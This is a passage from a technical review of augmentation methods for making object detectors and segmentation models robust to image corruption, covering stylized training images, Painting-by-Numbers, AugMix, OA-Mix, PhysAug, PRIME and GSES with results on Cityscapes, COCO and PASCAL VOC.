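$$T(c,s,\alpha) = g\bigl((1-\alpha)\,f(c) + \alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(c),f(s))\bigr)$$

Michaelis and colleagues stylized each training image at full strength ($\alpha = 1$), using a random painting from Painter by Numbers, a public collection of about 79,000 paintings. The rescaling is the same at every position, so objects stay in place and the original boxes and masks still apply.

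One training setup replaced every image with its stylized copy. Another kept the originals and added one stylized copy of each, doubling the training set. In both, the backbone started from weights pretrained on ordinary ImageNet.

### Results for object detection

The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. PASCAL VOC scores are AP50 and the others are AP.

| Dataset | Training images | Clean | mPC | rPC (%) |
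|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | originals | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| PASCAL VOC | stylized copies only | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9 |
| COCO | originals | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| COCO | stylized copies only | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6 |
| COCO | both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9 |
| Cityscapes | originals | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4 |
| Cityscapes | stylized copies only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5 |
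| Cityscapes | both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4 |

Adding stylized copies gave the highest mPC on all three datasets. On PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. On Cityscapes, mPC rose by 5.0 points, a 41% relative increase. The same detector also did slightly better in real rain and snow.

Replacing the original training images with stylized ones gave the highest relative performance under corruption (rPC) on every dataset, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 to 14.8 points, too large a loss to justify the gain.

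Stylized training helped least on COCO, even with the original images included, gaining 2.2 points under corruption and losing 1.7 on clean images. In the same benchmark, replacing ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-101 did better without any stylized images, raising mPC to 20.9 and clean AP to 38.5. The deeper backbone makes the detector slower, however, while stylization adds no computation after training. Stylizing the COCO images helped more than pretraining on Stylized-ImageNet.

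Damage to small objects may explain part of the COCO result. Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Trapped in texture bias?*, inspected a stylized version of COCO's validation images and found that some paintings made object outlines fade or dissolve. A detector trained on such images would have to find objects that are no longer visible. They also found that passing an image through the encoder and decoder changes fine textures and shapes even when the style strength is zero. Small objects were affected most. Their edges differed from the originals by almost the same amount at every strength, so reducing the strength would not protect them.

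This damage could matter a lot on COCO, which has many small objects. But Cityscapes also has many small objects, and adding stylized copies barely reduced clean accuracy there. The difference may be because Cityscapes images are much larger or because COCO has more classes to tell apart. Michaelis and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

Theodoridis and colleagues restored the object outlines by using the mask labels to stylize only the objects or only the background. They used these images only to test existing models. Such images might make better training data for instance segmentation, but this would have to be tested.

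### Stylizing segmentation data

Training on stylized images also makes semantic segmentation models more robust, although accuracy on clean images again drops when the stylized images replace the originals. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Hamscher, Heinert et al., 2025) trained DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone and SegFormer-B1 on Cityscapes, starting both from random weights so that pretraining wouldn't affect the comparison.

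They also introduced a way to apply the styles of several paintings to one image. They scatter $n$ random points over the image and assign each pixel to its nearest point, which divides the image into $n$ cells. Each cell receives its own style with probability $p$. The borders between cells create abrupt texture changes unrelated to the objects, so the model has to learn to ignore them.

To measure reliance on shape, they tested each model on two altered versions of the Cityscapes validation images. One smooths away texture while keeping strong edges, a process called edge-enhancing diffusion. The other cuts the images and their labels into pieces and shuffles them, which keeps texture but destroys shape. The shape-bias score is

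$$B = \frac{\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{shape}}/S}{\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{shape}}/S + \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{texture}}/T}$$

Here $\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{shape}}$ is the mIoU on smoothed images, and $\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{texture}}$ is the mIoU on shuffled ones. The constants $S$ and $T$ are the average scores of 22 segmentation models on the two tests. A score near 1 means strong reliance on shape, and a score near 0 means strong reliance on texture.

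The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training images | DeepLabv3+ clean mIoU | DeepLabv3+ shape bias | SegFormer-B1 clean mIoU | SegFormer-B1 shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 74.4 | 0.48 | 67.8 | 0.65 |
| One style per image | 59.9 | 0.77 | 59.2 | 0.81 |
| 4 cells, all stylized | 63.1 | 0.79 | 58.1 | 0.81 |
| 16 cells, all stylized | 63.4 | 0.79 | 56.7 | 0.78 |
| 16 cells, half stylized | 71.1 | 0.66 | – | – |
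| 16 cells, a quarter stylized | 71.9 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Smoothed images | 52.4 | 0.84 | 55.6 | 0.82 |

The corruption tests covered contrast loss, random noise, blur, removal of coarse detail, and scrambling of the image's frequency components. These differ from the Cityscapes-C corruptions, and some are extreme, such as reducing contrast to 1% of its normal level. Hamscher and colleagues report the share of clean mIoU retained under corruption, a measure similar to rPC. Training with 16 styles per image raised this share from 27.1% to 53.9% for DeepLabv3+, and training with four styles raised it from 32.5% to 57.8% for SegFormer-B1.

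Since clean accuracy fell, the rise in these ratios overstates the benefit. Multiplying each ratio by the clean score gives the average mIoU under corruption, which training on stylized images still raises substantially, from about 20 to 34 for DeepLabv3+ and from about 22 to 34 for SegFormer-B1. Stylized images therefore help even with a stronger backbone, although both models might have gained less if they had started from pretrained weights.

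Stylizing only some of the cells was a better compromise. With half of them stylized, DeepLabv3+ lost 3.3 points of clean mIoU instead of 11.0. All the partly stylized versions were about as robust to random noise as the fully stylized one, but under blur they did no better than the model trained on ordinary images. Someone worried mainly about sensor noise could probably use a small share of stylized cells.

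The drop in IoU also varies widely between classes. With 16 styles per image, DeepLabv3+'s IoU fell only about two points on cars, but it fell from 82.8 to 56.6 on buses, from 64.7 to 35.0 on trains and from 59.7 to 33.9 on motorcycles. Rare classes generally had the largest drops on Cityscapes. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of varied scenes, one style per image lowered IoU from 54.3 to 32.6 for sheep but only from 55.2 to 53.3 for bicycles. Hamscher and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of object had larger drops there, so it's hard to predict the losses without testing.

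### Painting-by-Numbers

Painting-by-Numbers reduces texture without paintings or a style-transfer network. (It has no connection to the Painter by Numbers collection.) Kamann and colleagues take the label map of a training image and paint each class in a random color, so that all cars might be purple and the road green. They then blend this flat picture with the photograph:

$$I_{\text{blended}} = \alpha\, I_{\text{painted}} + (1-\alpha)\, I_{\text{original}}$$

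At $\alpha = 0.9$, a pixel takes 90% of its value from the flat color and 10% from the photograph. Each image gets a random $\alpha$ between a lower bound of 0.50 or 0.70, depending on the backbone, and an upper bound of 0.99. This range was tuned on Gaussian noise. Exactly half of the images in each batch are blended this way. Training takes about 2.5% longer.

Robustness did not improve when Kamann and colleagues painted each class or object in its own average color, presumably because the color then revealed the class. When they used completely flat pictures ($\alpha = 1$) for half of each batch, the model learned to segment both photographs and flat pictures well but became no more robust to corruption. They suspect that the model treated the two as separate kinds of image, and that some of the photograph has to remain visible for what the model learns from painted images to apply to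 photographs.

The table shows DeepLabv3+ scores on Cityscapes before and after adding Painting-by-Numbers. The noise and blur columns each average four corruptions, and the noise scores exclude the strongest severities.

| Backbone | Clean mIoU | Noise | Blur | JPEG | All 16 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 73.0 → 72.2 | 14.8 → 22.1 | 48.1 → 43.7 | 20.3 → 17.6 | 32.3 → 36.4 |
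| ResNet-50 | 76.6 → 76.1 | 18.5 → 40.7 | 53.5 → 54.3 | 23.4 → 21.3 | 37.1 → 46.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.0 → 76.3 | 28.6 → 46.0 | 54.6 → 53.9 | 32.5 → 25.6 | 41.1 → 48.2 |
| Xception-41 | 77.8 → 78.5 | 34.3 → 50.8 | 55.6 → 55.7 | 38.5 → 15.7 | 44.6 → 50.8 |
| Xception-71 | 77.9 → 78.6 | 26.0 → 41.4 | 57.8 → 54.4 | 36.1 → 22.2 | 43.1 → 48.7 |

All five models improved on average, and clean accuracy changed by less than one point. With ResNet-50, mIoU rose from 10.7 to 35.7 under Gaussian noise, by 11.5 points under low contrast, and by 4.8 in fog. However, JPEG scores fell with every backbone, and blur scores fell clearly with two of the five. Snow scores changed by at most about two points in either direction.

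Kamann and colleagues attribute the failures to how each corruption affects object boundaries. Blur smears the edges, while JPEG compression damages them and adds false ones, so a model that has learned to rely on boundaries would have trouble with both. This explanation is plausible, and the painted layer certainly encourages this reliance, because its color borders always follow the correct labels.

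The successes may come partly from a resemblance between the training images and the test corruptions, which is a simpler explanation than shape. Painting-by-Numbers trains the model on photographs blended with flat colors. Lowering an image's contrast amounts to blending it with a flat gray, and fog blends distant objects with a pale haze. Mintun and colleagues found that such resemblance usually lowers error for classifiers. This resemblance doesn't explain the gain on noise as easily.

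The method needs a label for every pixel, which box annotations don't provide. A dataset with instance masks, such as COCO, provides some of these labels, but Kamann and colleagues tested only semantic segmentation on Cityscapes.

### Does a preference for shape explain the gains?

Geirhos and colleagues introduced Stylized-ImageNet in a 2019 study that tested classifiers on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ImageNet-trained networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. Training on stylized images made networks rely more on shape and made them more robust to corruption. Many later papers attributed the gain in robustness to the greater reliance on shape.

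Kamann and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the texture of one class at a time. For example, they filled all the cars in the validation images with the average car color and measured the share of car pixels that the model still found. The table gives some results for ResNet-50.

| Class filled with its average color | Found after ordinary training (%) | Found after Painting-by-Numbers (%) |
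|---|---|---|
| Car | 24.5 | 78.6 |
| Traffic light | 12.8 | 38.4 |
| Sidewalk | 21.1 | 53.8 |
| Person | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Wall | 40.7 | 34.2 |
| Building | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| Vegetation | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Terrain | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The result for cars fits the shape explanation well, since cars have a distinctive outline. Kamann and colleagues attribute the failure on buildings to the fact that buildings have no fixed shape and a lot of texture. They group vegetation and terrain with buildings, but neither model found more than a few percent of the vegetation or terrain pixels, so the results for those two classes can't show which model relies more on shape.

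The test also has two weaknesses. A car filled with flat color looks a lot like the flat regions in the Painting-by-Numbers training images, and this similarity may explain why the model did well. The score also ignores false positives, so a model can do well on a class by overusing its label. When Kamann and colleagues instead covered one class at a time with severe noise, the ordinary model found 94% of building pixels but only 4% of car pixels, because it labeled many noisy regions as buildings. Overusing the building label could also partly explain its high score on flat buildings.

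Other results in the same experiment are hard to attribute to shape alone. With only the road blurred, the ordinary model still detected 94% of it, while the Painting-by-Numbers model detected just 46%. The trial with completely flat pictures also fits the theory poorly, because that model could segment images with no texture but was no more robust to corruption than before.

The most direct test comes from image classification. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained on 20 ImageNet classes. The baseline trained on ordinary photographs. The other networks trained first on stylized photographs or on edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that a separate network extracts from photographs, and then on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs. All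 the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images.

The second column shows how many of 100 pictures with conflicting cues each network classified by shape. The last column shows its average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Special training images | Classified by shape (of 100) | Accuracy under corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
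| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps increased the preference for shape more than training on stylized photographs did, but accuracy under corruption fell slightly. The most robust network had one of the weakest preferences for shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as strong augmentation and that the preference for shape is a byproduct. Their best mixture resembles Painting-by-Numbers, since both blend a simplified picture with the original photograph.

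The comparison is not entirely even, because in the second stage of training, errors on edge maps counted only a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, stylized or not. But plain and stylized edge maps both had this low weight, and adding style still raised accuracy under corruption by 9.8 points, which is good evidence that varied styles help in their own right. Taking the styles from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

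The segmentation results of Hamscher and colleagues support the same conclusion, although they emphasize that shape bias and robustness rose together among their stylized models. DeepLabv3+ trained on smoothed images had the highest shape bias but was only slightly more robust than the baseline. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the shape-bias score uses the same kind of smoothed images. It is fairer to compare the models trained with one style and with 16 styles per image. Their shape-bias scores were almost the same, at 0.77 and 0.79, but the 16-style model kept twice as large a share of its accuracy under corruption as the single-style model, which kept about as little as the baseline.

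Noise in the stylized images may also explain part of the gain on noisy test images, because a model trained on them would also be trained on noise. Kamann and colleagues applied style transfer to Cityscapes and found the results visibly noisier than the originals, which is one reason they developed a method without style transfer. The artifacts that Theodoridis and colleagues found at zero style strength make this explanation more likely, and so does the finding that partly stylized images helped DeepLabv3+ against noise but not blur.

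Noise is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the stylized classifiers of Mummadi and colleagues also improved considerably under Gaussian blur. Training a detector on images passed through the encoder and decoder at $\alpha = 0$ would help settle the question. Those images contain the artifacts but no new style, so any gain would have to come from the artifacts.

More recently, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disputed that classifiers prefer texture. They point out that the images with conflicting shape and texture cues spread the false texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6-by-6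 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% on the shuffled images.

These percentages don't show which cue matters more, because the treatments differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape information. The improvement from a modern recipe is easier to interpret because both ResNets received the same altered images.

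*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), which also concerns classifiers, describes the link between shape bias and robustness as only a hypothesis. That seems right for detection and segmentation too, so developers should choose between these augmentations by how well the trained models score on corrupted images rather than by their shape bias.

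### Settings and computing cost

Michaelis and colleagues made one stylized copy of each image before training. Stylizing images during training instead lets the network see a new style each time. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) did this for small-image classifiers in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, restyling a random share of each batch. The table shows accuracy with and without TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen operation to each image. CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet contains small images in 200.

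| Augmentation | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 corrupted (%) | TinyImageNet clean (%) | TinyImageNet corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Stylization | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| Both | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |

Stylization still helped when added to TrivialAugment, but by four to five points instead of ten to thirteen, so their benefits partly overlap. These results are the best of three runs, so small differences are unreliable. If detectors behave similarly, a training recipe that already includes strong augmentation will gain less from stylized images than the 2019 Faster R-CNN did.

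Siedel and colleagues also found that full style strength worked best on real photographs, for both clean and corrupted accuracy. This is mild evidence that the benefit comes partly from the style itself, not only from encoder artifacts. The best robustness generally required a larger share of stylized images than the best clean accuracy did, so this share is worth tuning on the validation corruptions. When they added Mixup and CutMix, which merge pairs of training images, to a version of their method that also used computer-generated images, accuracy fell on both clean and corrupted images.

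Stylizing during training made each epoch about 2.7 times as long. Stylizing the images in advance takes less time overall if they will be used for several runs. Hamscher and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds per image for a single style and 4.1 seconds for 16 cells on an older graphics card. At those speeds, stylizing the 2,975 Cityscapes training images would take about eight minutes with a single style or 3.4 hours with 16 cells.

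For a detector, the safest starting point is to add one stylized copy of each image and keep all the originals. The baseline should train for the same number of steps. Otherwise, doubling the dataset also doubles the amount of training. It also makes sense to check a sample of the copies and remove those in which labeled objects have disappeared. Enlarging images before stylization and shrinking them afterwards may preserve more detail. Hamscher and colleagues did this for PASCAL Context, stylizing at 1,440 by 1,440 pixels and training at 480 by 480.

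For semantic segmentation, Painting-by-Numbers is worth trying first because it needs few extra resources, unless the camera compresses its images heavily. If scores on JPEG-compressed or blurred images fall, partly stylized images are a reasonable alternative, though no published study compares the two methods on the same corruptions. With either method, the scores for rare classes need checking before the new model replaces the old one.

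## Corruption augmentation that keeps boxes and masks valid

Stylized images and Painting-by-Numbers change how objects look but not where they are. AugMix and PRIME also move pixels, which can leave boxes and masks in the wrong place. Restricting or removing the geometric operations solves that problem but doesn't guarantee a gain. The same augmentation has helped a segmentation model and harmed a detector.

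### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted training images that vary a lot but still resemble the original. A long chain of random operations gives plenty of variety but soon makes the image unrealistic, so they blend the results of several short chains:

1. Make three copies of the image and apply one to three random operations to each, such as rotation, translation or posterizing (reducing the number of color levels).
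2. Average the three copies, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again using a random weight.

In symbols, with $x$ as the original image, $w_i$ as the weights of the copies and $m$ as the weight of the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

With the default settings, the original image contributes half of each pixel's value on average, and each altered copy contributes a sixth. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded contrast, color, brightness, sharpness, noise and blur operations to avoid training on the test corruptions. The consistency loss compares the model's predictions for the original and two mixed versions.

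This worked very well on small images. Across four networks, the average error on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 fell from 29.0% to 12.5%.

### What geometric operations do to boxes and masks

The damage from a misplaced box depends on the size of the object. If an object of width $w$ moves sideways by $d$ pixels and its box stays behind, the overlap between the old box and the correct one is

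$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

A ten-pixel shift makes the label for a car 200 pixels wide slightly inaccurate, with an IoU of 0.90. The same shift gives a pedestrian 20 pixels wide an IoU of 0.33, which would count as a miss even under the lenient AP50 threshold.

Moving the labels with the image fixes this when there is only one geometric operation. Shifts and flips cause no trouble, but rotation is harder because boxes have to stay upright. If a 100 by 200 pixel box is rotated by 15 degrees, the upright box drawn around it measures about 148 by 219 pixels, an area 63% larger. If the dataset has instance masks, it's better to rotate the mask and draw a new box around it.

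AugMix overlays several copies of an image, so moving the labels doesn't keep them valid. An object can appear at its original position and, more faintly, in up to three other places. No single box fits every copy of the object, and a pixel that blends car and road has no correct class.

| Operation | Effect on boxes | Effect on masks |
|---|---|---|
| Color change, noise or small filter | none | none |
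| Shift or flip of the whole image | can move exactly | can move exactly |
| Rotation or shear of the whole image | can move, but fit loosely | can move almost exactly |
| Warp inside a single box | still fit roughly | no longer match |
| Overlay of several moved copies | fit only one copy | fit only one copy |

The first row assumes that the object is still visible, but a strong color change can hide a gray car on a gray road even though every pixel stays in place.

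In two studies, plain AugMix improved detection on corrupted images but worsened it on clean ones. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) report in *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* that it raised a Faster R-CNN's mPC on Cityscapes from 15.4 to 18.1 but lowered its clean score from 42.2 to 39.5. They attribute the drop on clean images to unclear object locations. In *Defending Object Detection Models against Image Distortions*, Ofori-Oduro and Amer found that AugMix raised the score of YOLOv4, a one-stage detector, by only 1.1 points on corrupted PASCAL VOC images and lowered it by 1.5 on clean ones.

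AugMix also did worse than standard training in segmentation. In *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024) trained PSPNet, an older convolutional model, on Cityscapes. It reached 66.7 mIoU with AugMix and 69.9 with the standard recipe from a public software toolbox. On real bad-weather images from ACDC, it scored 22.2 with AugMix and 25.8 with the standard recipe. Misplaced labels could explain all these losses, but none of the comparisons removes only the geometric operations, so this explanation is untested.

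### OA-Mix

Lee and colleagues designed OA-Mix (object-aware mixing) to keep AugMix's variety without damaging the boxes. It has two stages.

The first stage divides the image into regions consisting of the labeled objects, the background and some randomly placed boxes. Each region gets its own random operations, so one car may become posterized while the road behind it changes color. Spatial operations apply to individual objects. They may warp an object within its own area, but they don't move it, and its box stays where it was.

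The second stage blends each region with the original. Objects differ in how much change they can take, so OA-Mix first estimates how clearly each one stands out. It computes a saliency map, which highlights parts of the image that its overall frequency pattern doesn't predict, and averages the map over the object's box:

$$s = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{x=1}^{w}\sum_{y=1}^{h} S_{x,y}$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the box and $S_{x,y}$ is the saliency at one pixel. The blend for each region $P$ is then

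$$I^{P}_{\text{mix}} = m\,I^{P}_{\text{aug}} + (1-m)\,I^{P}_{\text{orig}}$$

The weight $m$ is random, but its distribution depends on $s$. Objects with low saliency keep more of the original image. If a pixel has value 100 in the original and 200 in the altered image, it becomes 120 in a low-saliency object with $m = 0.2$ and 180 in a high-saliency object with $m = 0.8$.

Lee and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Cityscapes:

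| Training images | Clean | mPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.2 | 15.4 |
| Same operations for the whole image, no blending | 39.9 | 16.8 |
| Separate operations for each region, no blending | 40.5 | 17.5 |
| Separate operations, ordinary blending | 41.6 | 19.7 |
| Separate operations, object-aware blending | 42.7 | 20.8 |

Blending with the original image, an idea from AugMix, improved results under corruption the most, by 2.2 points. Only the object-aware version avoided a loss on clean images. Differences of about one point are less certain because results vary between training runs.

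OA-Mix keeps boxes valid, but warping an object inside its box would leave its instance mask with the wrong outline. Lee and colleagues tested it only on detectors. The safe adaptation for segmentation would be to use only color operations or to warp each mask together with its object.

### PhysAug

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PhysAug*, avoid spatial operations altogether. They start from a model of how light reaches a camera through the atmosphere and turn it into this augmentation:

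$$\mathrm{PhysAug}(x) = Q\,\bigl(\hat h_g(x) + \hat h_o(x)\bigr) + \Lambda$$

$Q$ is the strength of the incoming light, which they fix at 1. The other three terms work as follows:

1. For $\hat h_g$, they convolve the image with a random 3-by-3 filter. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbors, with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. This should imitate uneven illumination.
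2. For $\hat h_o$, they generate a striped wave for each color channel, multiply it by a grid of random numbers, and add several such patterns together. This should imitate dust and droplets that block the view.
3. $\Lambda$ adds the same small amount of light, at most 0.1, to the whole image.

The wave in the second step is

$$S(x,y) = C\cos\bigl(2\pi f\,(x\cos\omega + y\sin\omega + \phi)\bigr)$$

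where $f$ sets how close together the stripes are, $\omega$ their direction, $\phi$ their offset and $C$ their strength. Xu and colleagues draw $f$ and $\omega$ at random for each pattern.

A 3-by-3 filter can move detail by at most one pixel, and the other terms only add values to the image, so boxes and masks stay valid without adjustment. The method also requires no change to the network or its loss.

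The physical interpretation is harder to accept. A convolution treats every position the same way, so it can't brighten one side of a street and darken the other. The random numbers in the second step are Gaussian and uncorrelated between pixels, so the result should look much like Gaussian noise whose strength rises and falls in stripes.

### Scores on Cityscapes-C

The table averages the published scores within each group of corruptions, with brightness counted as weather. Each model is a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. *GIFT* describes scores from this setup as AP50, so they aren't comparable with the stricter AP that Michaelis and colleagues reported for Cityscapes-C.

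| Training | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.2 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 19.1 | 24.5 | 15.4 |
| Stylized images | 36.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 20.7 | 25.0 | 17.2 |
| AugMix | 39.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 18.1 |
| OA-Mix | 42.7 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| PhysAug | 42.6 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 26.2 | 28.9 | 22.6 |

OA-Mix beats AugMix on every corruption except zoom blur. AugMix scores highest of the five methods on zoom blur, possibly because its overlaid copies resemble that blur. The comparison with stylized images is less fair, because the stylized model here lost 5.9 points of clean accuracy, whereas Michaelis and colleagues lost almost none on Cityscapes when they kept the original images.

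Noise accounts for about three quarters of PhysAug's lead over OA-Mix. Under Gaussian noise, PhysAug scores 14.3, compared with 7.2 for OA-Mix and 0.5 for ordinary training. The two methods have equal averages on weather corruptions, where one would expect an augmentation based on atmospheric optics to have its largest advantage. PhysAug is better in snow and worse in fog and frost. These results fit the idea that the second step works mainly as noise training.

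Xu and colleagues' own tests don't settle the question. The filter alone reached 20.5 mPC, the wave patterns alone 20.2 and the full method 22.6, so both parts contribute. Removing the atmospheric light only lowered the score to 22.2. Blending the result with the original image, which had helped OA-Mix, reduced the score to 19.4. Perhaps PhysAug does so little damage to objects that blending only weakens the augmentation.

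In a second benchmark, the Diverse Weather Dataset, detectors train on sunny daytime scenes and are tested on night, rain and fog. PhysAug averaged 37.5 on the four difficult conditions, compared with 31.3 for OA-Mix. The ordinary detector's four scores average 28.6, although Xu and colleagues list 30.2. PhysAug also raised accuracy on the sunny test images from 50.4 to 60.2, which means much of the gain comes from a better detector overall. With PhysAug, the detector kept 62% of its sunny-day accuracy in the difficult conditions, up from 57% for the ordinary detector.

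Neither method makes up for a weak backbone. A frozen DINOv2 with the same head scored 29.3 on Cityscapes-C, compared with 22.6 for PhysAug. Among newer methods built on DINOv2, Cauvis, from *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), reached 35.6, and *GIFT* reached 43.5. It would be worth testing whether PhysAug improves these stronger models, but a project still using a ResNet-50 should probably change its backbone first.

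### PRIME helps on ADE20K and hurts on COCO

Yamada and Otani provide the clearest evidence that an augmentation can suit one task and not another. They fine-tuned a PRIME-pretrained ResNet-50 twice on each dataset, once with ordinary images and once with PRIME augmentation.

| Task and score | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with PRIME | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean AP | 36.42 | 31.47 | −4.95 |
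| COCO, corrupted AP | 28.30 | 24.80 | −3.50 |
| ADE20K, clean mIoU | 40.64 | 40.91 | +0.27 |
| ADE20K, corrupted mIoU | 28.56 | 30.56 | +2.00 |

On COCO, PRIME slightly reduced the share of accuracy lost under corruption, from 22.3% to 21.2%. If the detector had still lost 22.3% of its new clean score, it would have reached about 24.5 AP on corrupted images. The gain in robustness therefore added about 0.3 AP, far too little to make up for the lower clean accuracy.

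Misplaced boxes can't be the cause, because Yamada and Otani removed PRIME's geometric module. They suggest the cause may be that they used PRIME's default strengths, which its developers chose for ImageNet, or that they left out the consistency loss normally used with PRIME.

The untuned augmentation strengths are the more convincing explanation. A color change or random filter that leaves a large ImageNet object recognizable could hide a small COCO object. Segmentation on ADE20K depends less on small objects, since walls, floors and sky cover much of many images, though mIoU also counts classes with few pixels. Strong augmentation also tends to need longer training, so the detector may not have trained long enough. Scores by object size and a longer run at half strength would help separate these explanations.

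The missing consistency loss probably matters less. When Lee and colleagues added one to OA-Mix, clean accuracy and mPC each rose by only 0.4 points, and PhysAug works without one. The loss could matter more for PRIME, which changes images differently, but PRIME also lacked it on ADE20K and still helped there.

Yamada and Otani saw the same pattern across several sets of pretrained weights, including ordinary ImageNet weights and those of a Swin-T, so the choice of weights does not explain the difference either. Swin-T was still the best model on both clean and corrupted images when fine-tuned with PRIME.

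*PRIME* (2021) found that a diverse set of basic operations was essential for classifiers and that mixing was crucial. It also describes the method as easy to tune, which helps because a detector needs its own settings.

### Training directly on the distortions

The training set can also include the corruptions themselves. Ofori-Oduro and Amer trained YOLOv4 on all the PASCAL VOC images plus half as many distorted ones, spread evenly over the 15 standard corruptions. AP50 rose by 10.11 points under those corruptions and fell by 1.32 on clean images.

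Their own method, GSES, tries to avoid the clean loss by distorting only some of the pixels in an image:

1. Select half the training images and assign each one a type of distortion.
2. Make 100 distorted versions of the image.
3. Choose 75% of its pixel positions at random.
4. At each chosen position, collect the 100 distorted values, estimate their distribution and draw a new value from it.
5. Leave the other pixels alone, keep the original labels and add the new image to the training set.

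The estimate in the fourth step is a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian curve around each observed value $v_s$ and averages the curves:

$$\hat p(v) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{s=1}^{100} \mathcal N(v;\,v_s,\,h^2)$$

The constant $h$ is the width of the curves. The next table gives changes in AP50 relative to the ordinary YOLOv4. The last column covers the benchmark's four validation corruptions, which GSES training did not include.

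| Added training images | Clean | 15 standard corruptions | Four other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully distorted copies of half the images | −1.32 | +10.11 | – |
| GSES copies of half the images | +0.01 | +9.54 | +5.62 |
| GSES copies of all the images | −0.31 | +12.18 | – |
| Stylized images | +0.59 | +7.96 | +4.77 |

GSES kept nearly all the benefit of direct training and removed the loss of accuracy on clean images. However, both methods train on the test corruptions, which the benchmark's rules forbid, so the third column overstates how well they would handle corruptions they weren't trained on. On the four other corruptions, GSES beats training on stylized images by only 0.85 points. Ofori-Oduro and Amer trained each model five times and found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points in mPC. With that much variation, two single runs can differ by about 1.3 points by chance, so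 the 0.85-point lead isn't convincing.

On COCO, at the same lenient threshold, GSES raised accuracy by 24.6 points under impulse noise and 15.9 under Gaussian noise, but by less than one point under fog, low contrast or brightness changes. GSES draws each pixel separately, which breaks up the smooth structure of a blur or haze and leaves a grainy image. It may therefore be another form of noise training, whatever distortion it starts from.

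GSES got most of its gain from just four distortions, one from each group, improving by 6.93 points across all 15 corruptions. This allows a fairer experiment, in which a model is trained on one corruption from each group and tested on the others. Training directly on a corruption is reasonable when a developer knows the camera will cause it, as with JPEG compression at a fixed quality, as long as the final test also includes corruptions left out of training.

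GSES is slow to prepare. Generating one image took from 1.9 seconds for pixelation to 28 seconds for zoom blur on a 36-core machine. At the average of 5.8 seconds, producing copies of half the COCO training images one at a time would take about four days. Fully distorted copies are much faster to make, since each needs one distorted version instead of 100.

### Choosing operations and strengths automatically

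Zheng and colleagues choose augmentation strengths by measuring where a segmentation model's accuracy drops fastest. They use 24 basic operations. Twelve make one color channel lighter or darker, ten shift, shear or rotate the image in either direction, and the other two add Gaussian noise and blur. A strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the maximum). To make a channel lighter, for example, they replace each value $v$ with

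$$v' = \alpha\,v_{\max} + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

For each operation, they compare the model's accuracy with how much the images have changed. They measure this change by the kernel inception distance, or KID, which compares the features of clean and altered images in a pretrained network. They combine the two in a curve:

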